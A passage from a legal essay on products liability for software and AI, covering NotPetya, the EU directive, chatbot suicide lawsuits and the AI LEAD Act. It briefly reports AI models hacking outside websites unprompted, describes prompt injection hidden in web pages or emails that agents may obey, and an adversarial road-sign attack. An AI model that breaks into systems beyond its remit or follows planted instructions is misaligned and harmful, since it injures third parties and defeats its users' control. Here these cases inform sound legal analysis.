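The two positions are partly consistent. Someone can hold that judges shouldn't create a general duty to prevent other people's crimes and still ask Congress to create a specific one. But if the objection is also the moral one that giving a criminal an opening is a different and lesser wrong than doing the injury, a statute doesn't remove it. The relationship between seller and customer best reconciles the two positions. The company that sold the dentists their appointment program owed them a reasonably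 secure one, whether or not it also had a duty to fight crime.

Limiting financial claims to customers would exclude people who never bought the product. *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things* opens with the September 2016 attack on the website of the security reporter Brian Krebs, which was among the largest then on record. The attackers used hacked household devices. If Krebs sued the device makers, he would not be suing as a disappointed customer, and his claim would be close to the pure enabling that Goldberg and Zipursky criticized. By excluding such cases, the limit would ease both the hacker objection and the fear of unlimited liability.

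### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Musser also objects that reformers would expose the wrong company to lawsuits. In 2017 hackers backed by Russia slipped malicious code into accounting software from Linkos Group, a Ukrainian company. The attack, known as NotPetya, spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in losses, roughly as much as the CrowdStrike outage. A law that covered only security vulnerabilities would let victims sue Linkos, even though Musser thinks the company almost certainly could not have stopped such capable attackers. The same law would spare CrowdStrike, which most commentators think cut corners, because no hacker was involved in its outage.

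The charge is sound against the Solarium draft, which applied only to a "cyber incident" that a security vulnerability had caused or enabled. The draft would also have given companies nearing the ninety-day deadline an incentive to rush out a patch for a vulnerability, even if the patch crashed their customers' machines, because only the vulnerability could make them liable.

The evidence that Sharma and Zipursky would limit liability to security flaws is thinner. Musser observes that they refer only to cyberattacks and ignore harm from ordinary bugs, but that omission doesn't show that they would exclude such harm. Musser also acknowledges that it is unclear how many reformers would formally endorse a security-only duty. If Congress declared software a product and relaxed the economic loss rule for all defects, CrowdStrike's customers could argue that a safer design would have checked the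 faulty file before loading it. Only an express limit in the statute would spare the company.

Linkos might escape liability under the design-defect test if no feasible design would have kept out a government's hackers. A manufacturing-defect claim would be a greater danger. The Tylenol poisoner tampered with the capsules after they had left the factory, but the NotPetya code shipped inside Linkos's own software, which therefore departed from its intended design. If courts accepted that argument, Linkos would be liable however careful it had been. A statute based on the defect model should exclude liability for sabotage that reasonable precautions could not have prevented.

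### The European alternative

The European Union has already legislated on these questions. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It defines software as a product, including software used over the internet, and bars makers from avoiding liability by contract. It excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

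The Directive also does not reduce a maker's liability when a third party helped cause the damage. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give the example of a hacker exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. A maker may be liable for failing to supply the security updates needed to keep its product safe.

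European lawmakers, however, were much more cautious than Sharma and Zipursky about financial loss. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The Directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. Pure economic loss and breaches of privacy do not by themselves trigger liability. If a hacker exploited a defect in a family's backup software to erase its photographs, the family could therefore claim compensation. The dentists whose appointment book was encrypted, their patients whose records were exposed, and an airline that had to cancel thousands of flights would have to rely on other laws.

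## What carries over to AI systems

### The essay's place in work on AI liability

Sharma and Zipursky wrote about insecure software, and their essay has little direct connection to scholarship on AI liability. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Sharkey thanks both of them for feedback and quotes one sentence from the essay, their statement that products liability "chooses forward-looking proactivity rather than backward-looking conventionalism" because it looks for fault in the product and not in the defendant's practices. Sharkey uses the quotation to answer Ryan Abbott, a law professor who prefers negligence for AI. In a footnote, Sharkey criticizes both the essay and Dempsey for not considering how lawsuits bring out information about risks.

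Sharkey's shorter essay for Lawfare, *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), does not name Sharma or Zipursky, though it opens with a similar idea about judging AI products instead of developers' "often-opaque practices". Sharma moderated a panel with Sharkey and Choi, which Lawfare released as a podcast, *Old Laws, New Tech* (2024). These scholars plainly know one another's work, but Sharkey's argument about AI rests on medical regulation and the history of products liability and does not depend on the 2023 essay.

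Sharkey and Zipursky also start from rival theories. Sharkey wants courts to put liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and defended that view in a review of Zipursky and Goldberg's book on civil recourse. If a developer could cheaply have prevented a harm, Sharkey has most of her argument for liability, but Zipursky would also have to explain how the developer wronged the person suing.

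### Review before release, lawsuits after

Sharkey would have regulators review dangerous AI systems before release and let injured people sue afterward, as they can with many drugs and medical devices. Clinical trials never reveal everything about a drug, because the patients who later take it are more numerous and more varied than those in the trials. The threat of lawsuits pushes the maker to keep looking for new dangers and to report them to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can then require new warnings. Sharkey expects lawsuits to have the same effect on AI systems, which change with use and are used in situations that nobody tested. Until regulators have their own rules, lawsuits would supply the information they need to write them.

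The medical comparison is awkward because strict review tends to displace lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most products liability claims over high-risk devices that had passed the FDA's full approval process. That process takes an average of 1,200 hours of work, compared with 20 for the streamlined process, which leaves makers open to suit. Sharkey would let a case proceed if the plaintiff presented evidence of a risk the FDA had not considered. However, Congress has created no equivalent of the FDA for general-purpose AI, so only the lawsuit half of the medical model is available.

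### Whether an AI system is a product

Courts have long struggled with products that consist of information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable after readers of its mushroom guide ate poisonous mushrooms. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. Someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a mushroom, and Sharkey doubts that liability should depend on whether the system's answer was more like the guide or the chart. She would instead ask whether the technology is mass-produced and exposes society to widespread harm. ChatGPT would count as a product under this test, but a model trained to imitate one law firm's work might count as a service.

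The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies runs an app in which users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to one of them and killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that the characters' words were speech protected by the First Amendment.

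In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. The judge also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component part, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and supplied the computing power it needed. Similarity between the app and technology Google had made public would not have been enough.

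The ruling was preliminary, so the judge had to take Garcia's allegations as true and did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death. On the speech defense, she said only that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech. The court later refused to certify an immediate appeal, as National Law Review notes, and the parties settled on confidential terms. Law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that intermediate wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". The confidential settlement is evidence against Sharkey's expectation that lawsuits will bring out information, although the complaint had already made some of the boy's conversations public.

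The judge's distinction between design and expression is harder to apply to a trained model than to an ordinary app. An age check is a separate piece of software, but a character's stutter, which the judge treated as design, comes from the same model as its remarks about suicide. Garcia's lawyers could have argued that a tendency to encourage a despairing user was also design, and the company could have replied that each encouraging sentence was expression. Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products, as Sharma and Zipursky propose for software, but the statute could not override the First Amendment.

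Later rulings in the ChatGPT cases have concerned procedure. In February 2026 a California Superior Court judge grouped at least nine suits against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The name reflects the plaintiffs' theory and does not mean that the court has accepted it. In April a federal judge declined to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, in a dispute about overlap with the state cases, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Sharkey recounts that a California state court refused to treat social media platforms as products partly because users do not all experience the common algorithm in the same way. That reasoning may make the state cases against OpenAI harder to win, because conversations with a chatbot vary even more.

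### A safer design for a companion chatbot

Suppose a companion chatbot stays in character while a 16-year-old talks about harming himself. After his death, his parents' expert proposes a separate program that reads each conversation. If it detected serious risk, it would stop the role-play, give the number of a crisis line, and suspend the character for a day.

A detector is easier to defend as a reasonable alternative design than a differently trained model. It is a separate part with a price, and an expert can build and test one. Retraining might change how the chatbot behaves in thousands of unrelated conversations, and outsiders could not measure those changes without the company's model and a lot of computing power.

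The detector would interrupt other users, including novelists and people joking with friends. It would also cut off some lonely people who were using the chatbot to get through a bad night, and a few of them might be worse off.

Suppose, for illustration, that the app has 2 million users and that 20 of them kill themselves in a year after conversations of this kind. The detector would have reduced that number by 5, after counting any deaths its interruptions caused. It costs $1 million a year to run. It also wrongly interrupts 40,000 users, and if that nuisance is valued at $50 per user, it adds $2 million. If a court valued a life at $10 million, the detector would prevent $50 million in harm at a total cost of $3 million. It would be worth adopting even if it prevented only one death.

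But the parents must also prove that the safer design would probably have saved their son, which usually means a chance of more than 50%. On these figures, it would have saved only 5 users in 20, or 25%. If the families have no evidence except the averages, all 20 could prove that the design was defective and still lose. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival, but they mostly limit that rule to medical malpractice.

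The parents would therefore need evidence about their own son, and chatbot conversations are unusually well recorded. Their expert could run the stored conversation through the detector to see whether it would have triggered, and how long before the death. The parents would have more difficulty showing what their son would have done next, since every later message might have been different. His reaction to earlier interruptions would help, as would a psychiatrist's testimony. If the company had tested two versions of the chatbot on different groups of users, the results might show whether stopping a conversation reduces the danger.

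The suit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, shows how a defendant might respond. His family argues that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under that test, they would not have to prove an alternative design, but they would still have to prove causation. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). If those facts are right, a design that only offered more referrals would be a poor alternative. A design that ended the conversation would be a better one, because OpenAI could not point to 100 occasions when ending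 the conversation had already failed.

### Money lost through an AI agent

The economic loss rule is no obstacle in these cases, because someone has died. It becomes an obstacle again when an AI agent handles money. Suppose the dental practice from the earlier example lets an agent pay its bills, and the agent sends $80,000 to a scammer who emailed a fake invoice. The loss is purely financial and the dentists have probably accepted another liability waiver, so their legal position is no better than it was with their appointment program.

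At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Hawley called AI agents "a product" and said their makers should answer for reckless design if an agent crashed a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank, as reported in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Existing tort law treats these examples differently because the economic loss rule generally applies to claims by bank customers who could not reach their money, but not to claims by patients injured in the emergency room.

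Roll Call reports that AI companies have also disclosed cases in which their models hacked government websites and outside companies. If an agent breaks in without being told to, there is no human criminal, so critics can no longer object that the law is punishing a company for a criminal's choice. But the victims are usually strangers to the developer, so Musser's proposal to limit financial claims to customers and people in similar relationships would exclude them.

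### Tape on a road sign

In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. The camera system in a Tesla read the sign as 85, and the car began to speed up. Researchers call a deliberately misleading input like this one adversarial.

If mud had produced the same reading, engineers would have called the flaw a bug. Because a person can cause the misreading on purpose, the flaw is also a vulnerability. This example strengthens Musser's objection to security-only laws. Under such a law, a passenger could recover damages if a prankster had altered the sign but not if a storm had muddied it, even though the car made the same mistake. The defect test doesn't depend on whether someone caused the mistake deliberately. An expert could propose that the car check each sign against a stored map and ignore a sudden 50-mile-an-hour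 jump in the speed limit.

Agents have a similar weakness. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them. Training can make this less likely but cannot rule it out. Musser's main objection to the defect model assumes that flaws are hard to find and cheap to fix, but weaknesses of this kind are often easy to find and hard to remove. A court could decide whether the dentists' agent should have needed a person's approval before paying a new supplier, without examining how its maker had tested the model. The defect test may therefore work better for some AI systems than for ordinary software.

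It is less clear who should pay when the user means harm. Sharkey relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that makers of equipment sold without asbestos parts could have a duty to warn about those that others added later. By analogy, the maker of an image generator might have to add safeguards after learning that people were retraining it on images of child abuse. But the case arose under maritime law, and the Court limited the duty to products that required the dangerous part. A chatbot requires prompts, but they don't have to come from someone planning violence. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

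### Negligence, licenses and contracts

Choi has extended the malpractice standard from software to AI. He argues that AI design, like medicine, depends on subjective judgments that are risky but socially useful, and that products liability plays down the human work behind a system. Sharkey replies that a plaintiff in a products case can rely on that work too, including how developers cleaned the training data and tested the model. This is a fair answer to Choi, but it partly supports Musser, because a trial about data cleaning and testing would look much like a negligence trial.

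Abbott would instead compare the computer with a reasonable person, so that a court would judge a self-driving car roughly as it judges a driver. He fears that strict liability would discourage machines that are safer than people. Sharkey points out that courts mostly judge designs by a form of risk-utility test, which is much less severe than Abbott assumes, and that consumers may come to expect cars far safer than any human driver.

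In a later article, *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma argues that engineers should need a license to build commercial AI systems, and that the profession should write technical standards and discipline its members. She wants policymakers to focus more on controlling development and less on remedies for existing products. Her proposal is compatible with the 2023 essay, since doctors need licenses and drug makers still face products liability suits. But it suggests that Sharma thinks liability after the fact is not enough for AI. Licensing would also make Choi's standard easier to apply, because courts would have a recognized profession and written standards to consult.

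A contract-based approach suits the dentists' payment agent better than the companion chatbot. A business that buys an agent could bargain over who bears the loss from a bad payment, at least if the law stopped developers from imposing standard terms. A teenager can't sensibly bargain over the risk of suicide, and the driver of another car has no contract with the maker of the car that misread the sign. Musser applies the contractual limit only to financial loss, so the teenager and the driver would keep the right to sue for bodily injury.

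### Proposals in Congress and at the American Law Institute

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill that Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes closest to the defect model. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. It covers physical harm, financial injury and emotional distress, and it would void contract terms that waive a person's rights or unreasonably limit liability. These provisions would do for AI most of what Sharma and Zipursky want Congress to do for software.

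The bill judges both the product and the developer's conduct. A plaintiff who alleges a failure to take reasonable care in design would have to prove a reasonable alternative design, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". But a separate clause makes developers strictly liable for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition, whatever care they took, and doesn't repeat the requirement. A lawyer for the chatbot user's parents would surely try the strict liability clause first. The bill also defines "design" to include the selection of training data, testing, fine-tuning and unexpected behaviors. Under this definition a trained model has a design, but the definition includes the process of developing the model.

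The bill is also vague about who could recover financial losses. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the section creating the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, so the dentists' practice might not be able to sue. For those who can sue, the bill sets no cap on recovery and requires no relationship with the developer, so it doesn't address the fear of ruinous liability that Musser raises about software.

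PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page lists the bill as still with the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Other proposals from the fall of 2026 focus more on developers' conduct. The bill Hawley announced at the time of the hearing would make developers liable for reckless design, which is harder to prove than negligence. Paul Ohm of Georgetown, however, urged the senators to adopt strict liability. Senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the override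 covered state tort law, the draft would create something like Sharkey's premarket review but remove the lawsuits she pairs with it. In the House, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan has drafted a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, with Mark Geistfeld of New York University leading the drafting. The institute chose to write "Principles", which recommend what the law should be, because courts had decided too few AI cases for a Restatement to summarize. Such projects usually take years.
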